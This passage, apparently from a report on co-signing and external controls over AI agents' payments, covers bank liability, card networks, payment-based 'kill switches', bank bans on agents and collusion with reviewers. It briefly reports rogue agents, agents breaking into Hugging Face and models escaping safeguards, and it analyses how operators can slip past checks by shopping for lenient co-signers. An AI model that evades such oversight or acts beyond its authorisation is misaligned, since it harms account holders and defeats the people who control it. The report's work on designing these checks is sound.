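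The bank lost the comparable argument in *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012). Thieves made six transfers totalling about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a builder, and the bank recovered about $243,000. The bank's software had rated the transfers as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings or told Patco. The bank also asked its security questions for every transfer above $1, which gave malicious software on a customer's computer many chances to record the answers. Another federal appeals court found that the security procedure as a whole was not commercially reasonable and sent the remaining issues back to the lower court.

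Both cases concern thieves with stolen passwords, not AI agents, but they suggest how co-signing could spread without a law requiring it. Once outside co-signing is common and affordable, a bank could offer it to companies that use agents. A company that declined would find it harder to recover its money after a theft. *Patco* also suggests that a bank gains little from a co-signer whose warnings nobody reads, which was also the problem with Liminal's two correct refusals at WazirX.

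Article 4A's separate rule for mistakes could matter even more for agents. A bank and its customer can agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as duplicate payments, excessive amounts and wrong recipients. If the customer followed it and the bank did not, the bank bears a loss that the procedure would have prevented. A co-signature could be such a procedure. But under Citi's agreement, security procedures verify only that the customer authorised a transfer, and are "not intended to detect errors in the content of your instructions". A company that wants this protection would therefore have to negotiate for it.

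### Trust services in the European Union

The EU's eIDAS regulation covers trust services, such as issuing certificates for digital signatures and recording the time of a signature. Under Article 13, a provider is liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by failing to meet its obligations under the regulation. The victim normally has to prove the intent or negligence. But if the provider has the higher "qualified" status, which requires official approval, the law presumes it was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

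A presumption of fault would fit co-signers well because a company that loses $40,000 can't see how the co-signer reviewed the action, while the co-signer has the records. The co-signer would have to show that it was careful, but it would not have to pay for errors that a careful review would miss.

Article 13 also lets a provider limit its liability. The provider is not liable for damage from use of its service beyond limits that it disclosed to customers in advance and that other parties can recognise. A co-signer could similarly state in each signature that the signature covers payments up to $50,000 and that the co-signer checked only the six written conditions for the pump. A bank would then know not to rely on that signature for a $2 million wire.

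But the regulation doesn't make a trust service responsible for the merits of a transaction. A provider that correctly certifies the controller's key has met its duty even if the controller uses that key to buy a useless pump. A firm that only signs would probably have few duties beyond that unless its contract or another law required a proper review.

### What banks tell customers who use agents

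Some American banks have addressed this question in their contracts. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Citi, PNC and Citizens told customers in November that account holders are responsible for what outside AI agents do with their accounts, and that the banks won't reverse an agent's transactions, even if they were mistakes.

Citi's agreement largely supports this. It cautions customers against using outside agents. If they do, the bank treats everything the agent does as authorised, even when it conflicts with the customer's instructions. The same applies if the agent leaks the login and someone else uses it. Citi accepts no duty to investigate and leaves customers to monitor their agents. But the clause that makes customers responsible for an agent that exceeds its authority applies "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law", so the contract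 is less absolute than the report suggests.

These terms don't apply to agents that Citi itself provides. This exemption gives customers a reason to prefer the bank's own agents, but it doesn't commit Citi to covering those agents' mistakes. Other parts of the agreement still let Citi treat any instruction that arrives with the customer's login as the customer's own.

JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) had similar terms by March. The bank relies on an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them personally, and does not automatically screen them for "predictability, practicality or appropriateness". Customers who withdraw an agent's permission must keep proof that they did so in time. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises somewhat milder terms, which took effect on 24 November and under which requests through an outside AI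 tool "may be treated" as the customer's own. According to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise.

The banks have a reasonable case. They didn't choose the agent, and they usually can't see what the customer told it. But the terms also cover losses that a bank could prevent cheaply, such as those from a sudden series of large transfers to a new account. A bank that bears none of those losses has less reason to look for them.

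Courts probably wouldn't enforce all these terms. Federal law limits consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, and a contract can't take that protection away. However, a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it. Courts would have to decide whether this exception applies when the consumer gave access to software, and whether it still applies when a thief stole the login from that software. For business transfers under Article 4A, Citi's customers agree that its procedures are commercially reasonable, but a judge would still decide whether they are.

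Two less conspicuous terms could defeat a co-signature altogether. JPMorgan Chase warns that online access is separate from the signature arrangements on an account, so an agent with a login may be able to use an account for which it has no authority to sign. Under Citi's terms for business accounts, the online agreement prevails if it conflicts with a company's own resolution about who may approve payments. A board could therefore require an outside signature on every payment above $25,000, and the bank could still pay $40,000 on the agent's login alone.

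The company's written agreement with the bank therefore has to require the co-signature for every way money can leave the account. Under Article 4A, a bank that then paid without the co-signature would have failed to follow the agreed procedure, and would find it much harder to pass the loss on to the company.

### A co-signer too poor to pay

Liability does little to deter a firm that has little to lose. Suppose a co-signer with $50,000 in total assets is asked to approve a $2.4 million wire. If it approves without reviewing the request, it has a 0.5 percent chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $250, so it can charge $300 and expect a profit. A wealthy competitor that reviews the wire properly still faces an expected loss of about $2,460, so it has to charge more than eight times as much. Companies that choose by price would hire the first firm, even though it doesn't review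 requests and couldn't pay for the harm if a wire it approved turned out to be bad.

One remedy is to require co-signers to have enough capital, liability insurance or a large enough bond to cover the payments they approve. Banks could refuse any co-signature on a payment larger than the co-signer's available cover. EU law already requires qualified trust service providers to maintain sufficient financial resources or liability insurance.

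An insurer pays the claim and normally can't recover it from the firm it insures, so a fully insured co-signer is again tempted to approve payments without reading them. The insurer can reduce that temptation by making the co-signer pay the first part of each loss, raising its premium after claims, or auditing its reviews. A company that issues a surety bond, by contrast, can demand its money back from the co-signer after paying a victim, so the co-signer bears more of the risk as long as it is solvent. The bond must also be large enough to matter, unlike the small ones that California's escrow companies post.

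Wagman expects that insurers would offer this cover if losses were clearly allocated, since they can price a risk once they know who bears it. That is likely for scattered mistakes. The purchasing agent's co-signer misses about one wrong payment a day, so an insurer could soon estimate the cost. But if thieves find a forgery that gets past the co-signer's software, they can use it against every customer at once. If they took $40,000 from each of 500 companies in one day, a $5 million policy would cover only a quarter of the $20 million in losses. Insurers will probably limit their cover for such events or charge heavily for it, and a co-signer with many customers needs far more cover than its ordinary losses suggest.

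### When a signature lets the operator shift the blame

A co-signer that pays for every error it misses also protects the operator from the cost of its own carelessness. The company might switch to a cheaper agent that gets 2 percent of payments wrong instead of 0.5 percent. If the co-signer still catches 80 percent of the errors, its expected loss rises from $2 to $8 for each payment it reviews, while its fee stays at $3.

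The co-signer can raise its fee when the agent's record gets worse, or require notice before the company changes the agent. The company should also bear part of every loss, perhaps a fifth. If a thief gets $40,000, a company that has to pay $8,000 of it will still care how the account number was changed.

Outsiders harmed by a co-signed action, such as a stranger whose home address the agent buys, risk getting no compensation from anyone. The operator can say that an independent firm approved the purchase, and the co-signer can say, as an escrow holder might, that it owed a duty only to its client. The stranger may have no contract with either, and would have to work out which firm was at fault before suing.

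The law could prevent this by keeping the operator fully liable to outsiders who are harmed, whoever else signed. The operator could then recover some of the money from the co-signer under their contract. If the operator was bankrupt or had disappeared, the outsider could claim directly from the co-signer or its insurer. The co-signer would have to charge operators more if it thought they might disappear, and would have a strong reason to find out who they were.

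Detailed receipts would help settle who owes what. If the receipt for the pump shows that the co-signer agreed to confirm the account number and didn't, the company has a good claim against the co-signer. If it shows that the co-signer made every check it promised, and that the controller waived the delivery record, the company can't plausibly blame the co-signer for a pump that never arrived.

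## Payment networks and the concentration of veto power

Card companies have approved and refused payments between strangers for decades. Visa alone processed about 234 billion payments in its 2024 financial year. No other system of outside approval is nearly as large, and a few firms control most card payments.

### How a card payment goes through

Suppose the purchasing agent uses a company card to buy a $100 pressure gauge from an online shop. The shop's *processor*, which handles its card data, sends a request to the shop's bank, known as the *acquirer*. The acquirer passes it to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard, and the network sends it on to the *issuer*, the bank that gave the company the card. The issuer checks that the card is valid, that the company has enough credit, and that the purchase doesn't look like fraud. Its answer travels back along the same route, usually within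 a second or two. If the issuer approves the purchase, it sets aside $100 of the company's credit, and the banks settle the payment a day or two later.

The issuer decides on each purchase, but the other firms can refuse too. A network can ban whole categories of goods or expel a bank that breaks its rules. An acquirer or processor can drop the shop as a customer. A shop loses one sale when the issuer refuses a purchase, but being dropped by its acquirer can end its card business. Mastercard keeps a list, called MATCH, of merchants that acquirers have dropped for reasons such as excessive fraud. Acquirers have to check it before they take on a new merchant, and an entry normally stays there for five years.

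A customer who is unhappy with a purchase can dispute it through the issuer, often for up to 120 days. The issuer takes the money back from the acquirer (a *chargeback*), and the acquirer takes it from the shop. The shop can respond with evidence, such as a signed delivery record. If the issuer and acquirer still disagree, the network decides the case.

Issuers can approve payments within two seconds in large part because chargebacks allow mistakes to be corrected over the next four months. Cards are therefore a poor model for irreversible actions, such as deleting records or sending cryptocurrency.

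Common rules matter just as much. The shop has no contract with the company's bank and may never have heard of it, but that bank and the shop's own bank have accepted the same rulebook, which also sets out in advance who bears each kind of loss. Everyone who checks the payment receives a fee. On a $100 credit card purchase in the United States, the issuer might receive $1.80, the network 15 cents, and the acquirer and processor 35 cents, which leaves the shop with $97.70.

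The issuer checks rules and, in part, acts as a guarantor. It usually sees the shop, the amount and the time, but not what was bought, so it is a bad judge of whether a purchase makes sense. It is much better at noticing a stolen card than the purchase of a gauge nobody needed. PYMNTS similarly notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

### Denton's case for using this power

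In a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton argued that governments could use payment systems to control AI agents. Denton works on payments at the Bank and was writing in a personal capacity.

The argument starts from a comparison with computer chips. Governments have considered controlling the chips that developers need to train large models, because only a few companies make them and outsiders can count them and restrict who gets them. But an agent can become much more capable after training, for example if it gets a web browser or can run code. Access to money improves an agent in a similar way, because it can then hire people, buy advertising, or rent computers to run copies of itself.

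Financial access has the same useful properties as chips. It comes in exact amounts, and most of it runs through a few banks and payment networks that can see and block transactions. Governments already rely on these firms to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. If fears about agents prove exaggerated, a government can easily restore access by raising the limits.

Denton suggests registering the accounts that agents control, limiting what they can buy and how much they can spend, and referring unusual payments for review. Authorities could also prepare to cut off agents in an emergency, as "a de facto 'kill switch'". People's own accounts would keep working.

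An agent could try to avoid payment networks by using cryptocurrency, but Denton argues that most suppliers and workers still want ordinary money, so the agent would sooner or later have to use an exchange that regulators can reach. Enforcement only has to make misconduct difficult. This argument is fairly convincing for an agent that needs to keep buying things, but less so for one that already has what it needs. Blocking payments would have done little to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since OpenAI was already supplying their computing power.

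The larger practical difficulty is telling agents and people apart. A spending cap for agents doesn't limit an agent that logs in with its user's password, because the bank mistakes it for the user. Registration would mostly cover operators willing to register.

### Three disputes over refused service

Veto power concentrated enough to stop a dangerous agent can also stop a lawful business, and the people who use it sometimes disagree about who made the decision.

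The US Department of Justice began Operation Choke Point in 2013. The department investigated the banks and processors that handled payments for fraudulent merchants, rather than pursuing the merchants one at a time, and sent more than 50 subpoenas. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud by online lenders whose payments it handled.

Payday lenders and Republicans in Congress called the operation an attack on legal businesses that officials disliked. They pointed to a list of merchant types that a bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had associated with high risk. The list included sellers of firearms and fireworks as well as Ponzi schemes. The regulator withdrew it in 2014. The Justice Department said it was pursuing only fraud, and its internal ethics office concluded in 2015 that its lawyers had not improperly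 targeted lawful lenders. The department said in 2017 that the operation was over.

Both accounts could be largely true, because a bank can drop lawful customers without anyone asking it to. Suppose a processor earns $1,000 a year from a merchant and would face a $2 million penalty if the merchant turned out to be a fraud. It would make more money by dropping any merchant with more than a one in 2,000 chance of causing that penalty. At that threshold, it could turn away a whole industry in which nearly every merchant is honest.

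In July 2025, the game shop Steam banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors or of the card networks and banks behind them, and removed a number of sexual games. About a week later, itch.io, a site for independent games, hid all its adult games from search and browsing, including many that nobody had complained about. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had asked payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games depicting rape, incest and child abuse. It said it went to the payment companies because Steam had ignored its complaints.

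Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring any restriction, and said "we allow all lawful purchases on our network". Valve, which owns Steam, said that Mastercard had not spoken to it directly, and that processors had rejected its policy of selling whatever was legal, citing a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage the network's brand. Stripe, one of itch.io's processors, blamed its banking partners' restrictions. Each firm could attribute the decision to another, so a developer whose game was removed had nobody to appeal to.

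The third dispute concerns banks themselves. In an executive order signed in August 2025, President Trump accused financial institutions of refusing customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business, and named Operation Choke Point as a precedent. He told regulators to look for past cases of unlawful refusal and to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise banks. He also said banks should base these decisions on individual, objective assessments of risk.

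Large banks denied closing accounts for political reasons. They blamed supervisors and money-laundering laws, which punish a bank much more for serving a criminal than for turning away an honest customer. Those laws also forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them as suspicious, so it sometimes can't explain a closure. The banks' explanation is plausible but hard for an outsider to check, and a bank that had acted out of political dislike could give the same one.

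For AI agents, the Steam case is probably the most informative of these. No law was needed, and the rule the processors reportedly cited concerned a brand rather than a crime. A spending control built to restrain dangerous agents could similarly be used to decide which lawful things people's agents may buy.

### American banks and outside agents

Large American banks have already begun to use their veto on agents. In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move customers' money, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The banks still let authorised services read account balances. Schwab was blocking Muse, a personal assistant Meta had launched the month before, dozens of times a week.

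The banks gave security as the main reason. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands and said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that customers were giving agents their passwords, and that many banks couldn't tell whether an agent was following the user's instructions. Some agents had phoned call centres or appeared to act on their own. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley, which was also blocking agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But the underlying weakness seems real. Two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said in June, well before Muse, that banks had not designed their fraud and identity checks for software acting as the customer.

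The banks also have a lot of money at stake. Albu cites the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who warned that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3 and 5 percent. The average American checking account pays 0.1 percent. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings. A household with $10,000 in an average checking account would earn $320 to $490 more a year if an agent moved the money.

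According to the same article, lenders themselves brought up the movement of deposits with regulators, who privately welcomed the restrictions. A sudden loss of cheap deposits could leave banks with less to lend, which is a legitimate public concern but not a reason to think that a particular transfer is fraudulent. A bank that blocks a transfer to protect its funding is acting as a party to the deal rather than as a co-signer.

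Some of the banks are developing competing products. JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, a service that moves customers' idle money for them, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) compares the ban to JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts. JPMorgan had found that only 13 percent of data requests to its systems came from customers making transactions. The dispute ended when Plaid agreed to pay for access, which suggests that payment can resolve at least some objections to outside access.

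Other evidence supports the banks. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that banks were also tightening controls on their own agents, which they would have no reason to do if they only wanted to keep out competitors. Amazon, which doesn't depend on cheap deposits, blocked Muse from its marketplace in September and said the agent appeared to capture and store customers' login details. But Amazon has its own reasons for keeping shoppers away from rival assistants, so its block is weaker support than it looks.

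A bank could ban agents today either to protect security or to keep deposits, so the ban alone doesn't show which motive matters more. The difference should become visible once an agent has its own identity, a spending cap and a permission that the customer can cancel. A bank worried about security should then let the agent move money, at least between the customer's own accounts, while a bank worried about deposits would find a new objection. Bank of America's current position is consistent with allowing such transfers, since it is working with agent developers on liability rules and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. But even that approval would slow the loss of deposits, because many customers won't bother to confirm a transfer that earns them $30 a month.

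Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, study this conflict with an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform, such as a bank or shop, that controls the user's account. A *delegation right* is the user's right to let an agent do things in the account that the user may already do by hand. If the platform can refuse any agent, it can wait until the provider has spent money making its agent work there, then threaten to exclude the agent unless the provider pays. Providers and users expect this, so they invest too little. If users can admit any agent, providers invest too little in safety because other people bear part of the harm the agents cause.

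Zhang and Xu prefer certification. An agent would have to show, among other things, that the user authorised it, that the user can cancel the authorisation, and that an auditor can check what it did. The platform could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated, but could still refuse an uncertified one. In the model's simulations this works better than giving either side full control, though Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from a real dispute. They also find that no rule is best everywhere, and that platform control does better where the main danger is to third parties or to the platform's security. Banks could reasonably be counted as such a case.

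An agent that logged in with a stored password would probably fail certification, so even under this scheme the banks could have blocked much of what they saw in October, but not every outside agent. The outcome would depend heavily on who wrote the certification standard, because banks that controlled the standard could make it impossible to meet and regain their full veto.

### What several vetoes cost

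A firm with a veto can also charge for not using it. Suppose operators want to carry out 1,000 actions whose value to them ranges evenly from $0 to $10, and an action goes ahead only if it is worth more than the total fee. To keep the arithmetic simple, count money in units of $10, so that the share of actions that go ahead is

*Q* = 1 − *P*,

where *P* is the total fee. Checking costs nothing, and *n* co-signers must all approve, each setting its own fee *p*.

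If one co-signer raises its fee by a tiny amount, it gains that amount on every action that still goes ahead, a share *Q* of the total. It also loses its fee *p* on the few actions that the increase prices out. The two effects balance when *p* = *Q*. All *n* co-signers reason in the same way, so *P* = *nQ*. Substituting this into the first equation gives *Q* = 1 − *nQ*, and therefore

*Q* = 1 / (*n* + 1).

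| Co-signers who must all approve | Fee each charges | Total fee | Actions that go ahead, out of 1,000 | Co-signers' combined income | Operators' combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 500 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| 2 | $3.33 | $6.67 | 333 | $2,222 | $556 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $8.00 | 200 | $1,600 | $200 |

As the number of co-signers grows, each charges less, but the total fee rises and fewer actions go ahead. The co-signers' combined earnings also fall, because each ignores the business that the others lose because of its fee. The French economist Cournot described the same problem in 1838, using the example of one firm that sells copper and another that sells zinc to brass makers.

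If the four co-signers agreed on a total fee of $5 and split it, their combined income would rise from $1,600 to $2,500, and operators would gain too. Card networks do something similar by setting a standard fee that the acquirer pays the issuer, so a shop doesn't have to bargain with thousands of banks. But firms that can agree on a fee can also agree on a high one. Since 2015, the EU has capped these fees at 0.2 percent of the purchase for consumer debit cards and 0.3 percent for credit cards.

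The formula shows that an extra veto has a cost even if the new co-signer never refuses anything. It doesn't show that one veto is always better than four, because it leaves out the harm that co-signers prevent. A veto-holder can also ask for something other than money, such as customers' data or the use of its own product, with similar effect.

### Shopping for the laxest signer

If any one of many co-signers can approve an action, competition should push fees down to the cost of checking. In the example, which assumes no costs, all 1,000 actions would go ahead. But operators can then choose co-signers for their leniency.

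Banks already differ in this way. Yang, in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, reports that some smaller American banks let agents access accounts while the largest keep them out, so customers who want an agent to manage their money have a reason to switch. A small bank that admits agents may be careless, or it may have few idle deposits to lose and so have judged the risk without a conflict of interest. Customers can't easily tell which, and a thief could exploit the access in either case.

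An operator can also keep asking co-signers until one approves. If each co-signer independently catches 80 percent of wrong payments, a wrong payment has a 20 percent chance of approval when the operator asks one co-signer, 67 percent when it can ask up to five, and 89 percent when it can ask up to ten. Going straight to a bad co-signer is even simpler. If nine out of ten catch 80 percent of wrong payments and the tenth catches 10 percent, operators who want an easy approval will all go to the tenth and avoid the nine careful ones.

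Random assignment fixes most of this. If the bank picks a co-signer at random for each payment, the same ten co-signers catch 73 percent of wrong payments on average. The bank can also refuse to submit a rejected payment to another co-signer. But co-signers who receive work at random have less reason to offer low fees, so the bank has to set the fee or invite bids for a place on the list.

The co-signers could instead share a record of refusals, as acquirers do with MATCH. That would stop repeated attempts but also spread mistaken refusals. The automated co-signer in the earlier example refuses about 24 of the purchasing agent's payments a day, and 20 of those payments are proper. A shared blacklist would therefore list mostly honest suppliers. It would do less damage if each entry covered only the refused payment, gave the reason, and expired after a few days.

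### Limits on the power to refuse

Since 2018, EU payments law has required banks to let licensed outside firms start payments from a customer's account if the customer consents. A bank can block such a firm only for objectively justified and documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. It normally has to tell the customer why, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. This is close to what Zhang and Xu propose, and it shows that a legal system can limit a bank's veto without abolishing it. The law leaves open how agents should get a licence, and the customer usually still has to authenticate each payment.

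The United States has no settled equivalent. In August 2026, a federal rule on customers' right to share their bank data was still pending. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expected either banks or technology companies to sue over the fees it allowed. Lawyers cited in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* said the blocking of agents may also end up in court.

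A co-signing scheme could write similar limits into its rules from the start. The first would be an open roster, which any firm can join if it meets published requirements for capital, independence and accuracy. This lowers fees and lets an operator refused by one firm try another. It discourages operators from shopping for a lenient co-signer only if the requirements include testing with planted errors and someone removes the firms that fail.

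A duty not to discriminate would require co-signers to apply the same conditions to every lawful action, whoever proposes it. Card networks have traditionally had a similar rule, under which a shop that accepts one bank's cards must accept those of every other bank in the network. The duty is much easier to enforce against a co-signer that checks only a narrow set of conditions than against one that judges the merits of each action, because the latter can nearly always find a respectable reason to refuse.

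Written reasons would help a refused party learn who made the decision. Issuers often decline a card with a code that means little more than "do not honour", and Steam's developers got even less. A co-signer should state which condition failed and, if it is following someone else's rule, name whoever made that rule. Thieves can also learn from the reasons what to change, so the co-signer could give the operator a short explanation and keep the full one for an auditor or regulator, who can read it even when the law forbids telling the customer.

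A co-signer that dislikes a request but doesn't want to defend a refusal can also veto it by leaving it unanswered until the deadline passes. The request should then go to another co-signer on the roster, and the first should lose its fee.

Appeals take little time if refusals are few. At five minutes each, one reviewer could hear appeals of all 24 daily refusals in two hours. But the reviewer may release wrong payments as well as proper ones. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong payments, appeals would let through two of the four that the software had stopped. Appeals should therefore require new evidence, such as confirmation of the account number from the supplier's bank, which an honest supplier can usually provide quickly.

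The remaining problem is that a co-signer can fail or go offline. A service that works 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If four such services must all approve and their failures never overlap, payments stop for about 35 hours a year. If one co-signer must approve, and a substitute that fails independently can take its place, both would be down for only about half a minute a year.

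Card networks already act as substitutes for issuers that don't respond, approving or declining purchases within limits the issuer set beforehand. But one fault can disable both a system and its substitute. In June 2018, a partly broken switch in a Visa data centre prevented the backup from taking over, and about 5.2 million payments across Europe failed.

A substitute can also be an attacker's real target. In the KelpDAO theft, the verifier fell back on two corrupted servers. A substitute co-signer should therefore apply the same conditions as the regular co-signer and approve only small, reversible payments until the regular one returns.

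None of these rules offers much protection from a government that pressures every co-signer at once. In Operation Choke Point, switching banks would have helped a merchant little if every bank feared the same subpoena. Publishing reasons for refusals would at least make such pressure easier to notice, and the law could require officials to put in writing any request that a co-signer refuse a lawful action. An executive order is a weak safeguard because the next president can revoke it.

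## Collusion with the co-signer and capture of the co-signer

An open roster, written reasons and appeals protect operators from a co-signer that refuses too much, but offer little protection from one with a private reason to approve a wrong payment. *Collusion* is an agreement to approve a bad action, for example when a thief pays a reviewer at the co-signing firm to approve a forged $40,000 invoice. *Capture* is a lasting bias in the co-signer's judgement in favour of those it should be checking, and it needs no agreement. For example, a firm that earns most of its income from one client may start giving that client the benefit of the doubt.

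Collusion usually leaves evidence that a prosecutor can use, such as a bank transfer or a message. A captured co-signer may have broken no law and may believe that its reviews are fair. Threats of punishment therefore do little against capture, and the remedy has to change whom the co-signer depends on for income.

### The price of a corrupt approval

The standard economic model of collusion comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper published in a journal the following year. The model has a principal who owns a business, a human agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent for the principal. Output depends partly on the agent's effort and partly on conditions the principal can't see. When conditions are good, the agent can work less, produce a mediocre result and blame bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions,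 and can hide that proof but can't forge it. If the proof shows that conditions were good, the agent gains from the supervisor's silence and can share the gain with the supervisor.

The principal can prevent bribery by paying the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the agent could pay to hide it. In the model, the principal never does worse by choosing a contract under which no bribe is worth paying. But such a contract is expensive. The principal has to fund the rewards, and to keep them small it has to reduce what the agent can gain by hiding good conditions. It does this by accepting less output whenever conditions appear bad.

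For a co-signer, the proof might be a notice from the supplier's bank that the account number on an invoice is false. A co-signer that hides the notice and approves the payment looks the same from outside as one that never found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case in which the agent pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking. That leaves even less evidence, because there is no notice to hide. The paper finds that the principal can ignore this second kind of collusion when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. This condition covers looking up an account number, but not a long investigation of a new supplier.

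Tirole's assumption that nobody can forge proof also rules out extortion. A real co-signer could threaten to refuse a proper payment unless the supplier paid it something. Requiring the co-signer to name the failed condition and produce the evidence when it refuses brings co-signing closer to Tirole's model.

A simple formula shows when a bribe pays. Let *G* be what the thief gains from the approval, *q* the chance that someone later detects the corruption, and *S* what the signer would then lose, including a job, future income and fines. The signer will want more than *q* × *S*, and the thief won't pay more than *G*, so a deal is possible when

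*G* > *q* × *S*.

If the co-signer has $250,000 at stake and a 10 percent chance of being caught, its expected loss from colluding is $25,000, so a bribe has to exceed that amount. The forged invoice brings in $40,000, which is enough to cover such a bribe and leave a profit.

| Corrupt deal | Thief's gain | Lowest total bribe | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One payment, one signer, 10% chance of detection | $40,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
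| One payment, one signer, 20% chance of detection | $40,000 | $50,000 | No |
| One payment, two signers, 10% chance of detection | $40,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Four payments, one signer, 20% chance of detection for each | $160,000 | $148,000 | Yes |

Doubling the chance of detection works as well as adding a second signer, and may be cheaper. The last row shows a weakness in both. The signer can lose the $250,000 only once, so a series of corrupt approvals costs the thief less per payment than a single one. If the thief collects all four payments before anyone reacts, the chance of detecting at least one is 59 percent, and the signer's expected loss is about $148,000. Very large payments have the same problem. At a 10 percent chance of detection, a single signer would need to have $24 million at stake to be too expensive for a thief who wants $2.4 million. A large firm might have that much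 at stake, but the thief can approach the firm's reviewer, who doesn't.

Tirole's reward for proof, under which the company pays the reviewer for every fraud the reviewer exposes, also raises the price of collusion. A corrupt reviewer gives up that reward as well as risking detection, so at a 10 percent chance of detection, a reward of just over $15,000 is enough to make the $40,000 deal fail. Paying the reward still leaves the company almost $25,000 better off than if the theft succeeded. But a reward that large gives a reviewer a reason to stage frauds with a friend and expose them.

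Choosing the reviewer at random also helps, because the thief doesn't know whom to bribe. Suppose the bank picks one of ten reviewers at random after the agent commits to the payment, and honest reviewers catch 80 percent of wrong payments. A thief who has bribed one of the ten still has a 72 percent chance of being stopped. Random selection also breaks up the series in the last row of the table, because the bribed reviewer can't promise to handle the next payment.

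### Experiments with two decision-makers

The formula assumes that bribing two signers costs twice as much as bribing one. Economists have tested a version of this idea, the *four-eyes principle*, under which at least two people must approve a decision. In several of their experiments, adding a second decision-maker made corruption more common.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people in Munich play a bribery game. One player, acting as a firm, could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. The official could reject the money, or keep it and then choose whether to do the firm a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the firm 16 and took 24 from the public. The public was represented by either a group of other participants or a donation to the charity Doctors without Borders. Everyone kept the same partners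 for ten rounds.

With one official, 25 percent of the possible corrupt deals succeeded. When two officials had to agree, 47 percent succeeded if each received the full tripled bribe, and 42 percent if they split it. If the two had decided independently, each willing a quarter of the time, about 6 percent would have succeeded.

The procedure helps explain the difference. The two officials first decided separately. If they disagreed, each learned the other's choice and decided again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. Either could block the deal by refusing until the end. Yet when the officials first disagreed about the favour, the deal went through 73 percent of the time with full bribes and 53 percent of the time with split ones. Only 12 percent of statements in their messages mentioned the harm to others, while 56 percent argued for a strategy that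 would keep the bribes coming or make them larger.

Part of the result may reflect better planning rather than weaker morals. An official who thought only of the immediate payoff would take the bribe and do nothing for the firm, which would stop the corruption. Pairs seem to have understood better than single officials that doing the favour would bring more bribes later. They were more likely to reward large bribes and somewhat less likely to reward small ones. This explanation applies directly to a co-signer that deals with the same thief or client for months, but less to one that faces a single theft.

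If the first refusal had been final and the officials had made the same first choices, corrupt deals would, by Schikora's figures, have succeeded 24 percent of the time with full bribes and 22 percent with split ones. This would have removed the increase, but adding the second official would still have made almost no difference. *counter-sign* makes any rejection final, but it doesn't stop two approvers from talking before they answer.

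*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) made a similar comparison in China and Germany. In both countries, groups were more corrupt than individuals, whether offering or taking bribes. The exception was German women, who were less corrupt when they decided in a group.

An experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch is evidence to the contrary. They put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree before a bribe went out. According to *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024), the second person made no difference when people played once but reduced bribery when they played repeatedly. The two bribers couldn't talk to each other, unlike the groups in the other two experiments.

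*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) tested whether talking was the reason. A bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. Both officials accepted 41 percent of the bribes when they could chat and 25 percent when they couldn't. Individual officials accepted about as often with chat (52 percent) as without (50 percent), so chatting mainly helped them make the same choice. This is a student seminar paper whose 177 participants played for snacks, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern in the larger studies.

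Verbel's own experiment suggests that sharing a decision can make corruption easier even when the people involved don't discuss it. Participants could take money at a third person's expense, either by accepting a bribe someone else had offered or by embezzling it alone. The payoffs were identical, but people were 9 percentage points more likely to take the money when taking it required two people. Verbel thinks this is because each person felt less responsible for the outcome.

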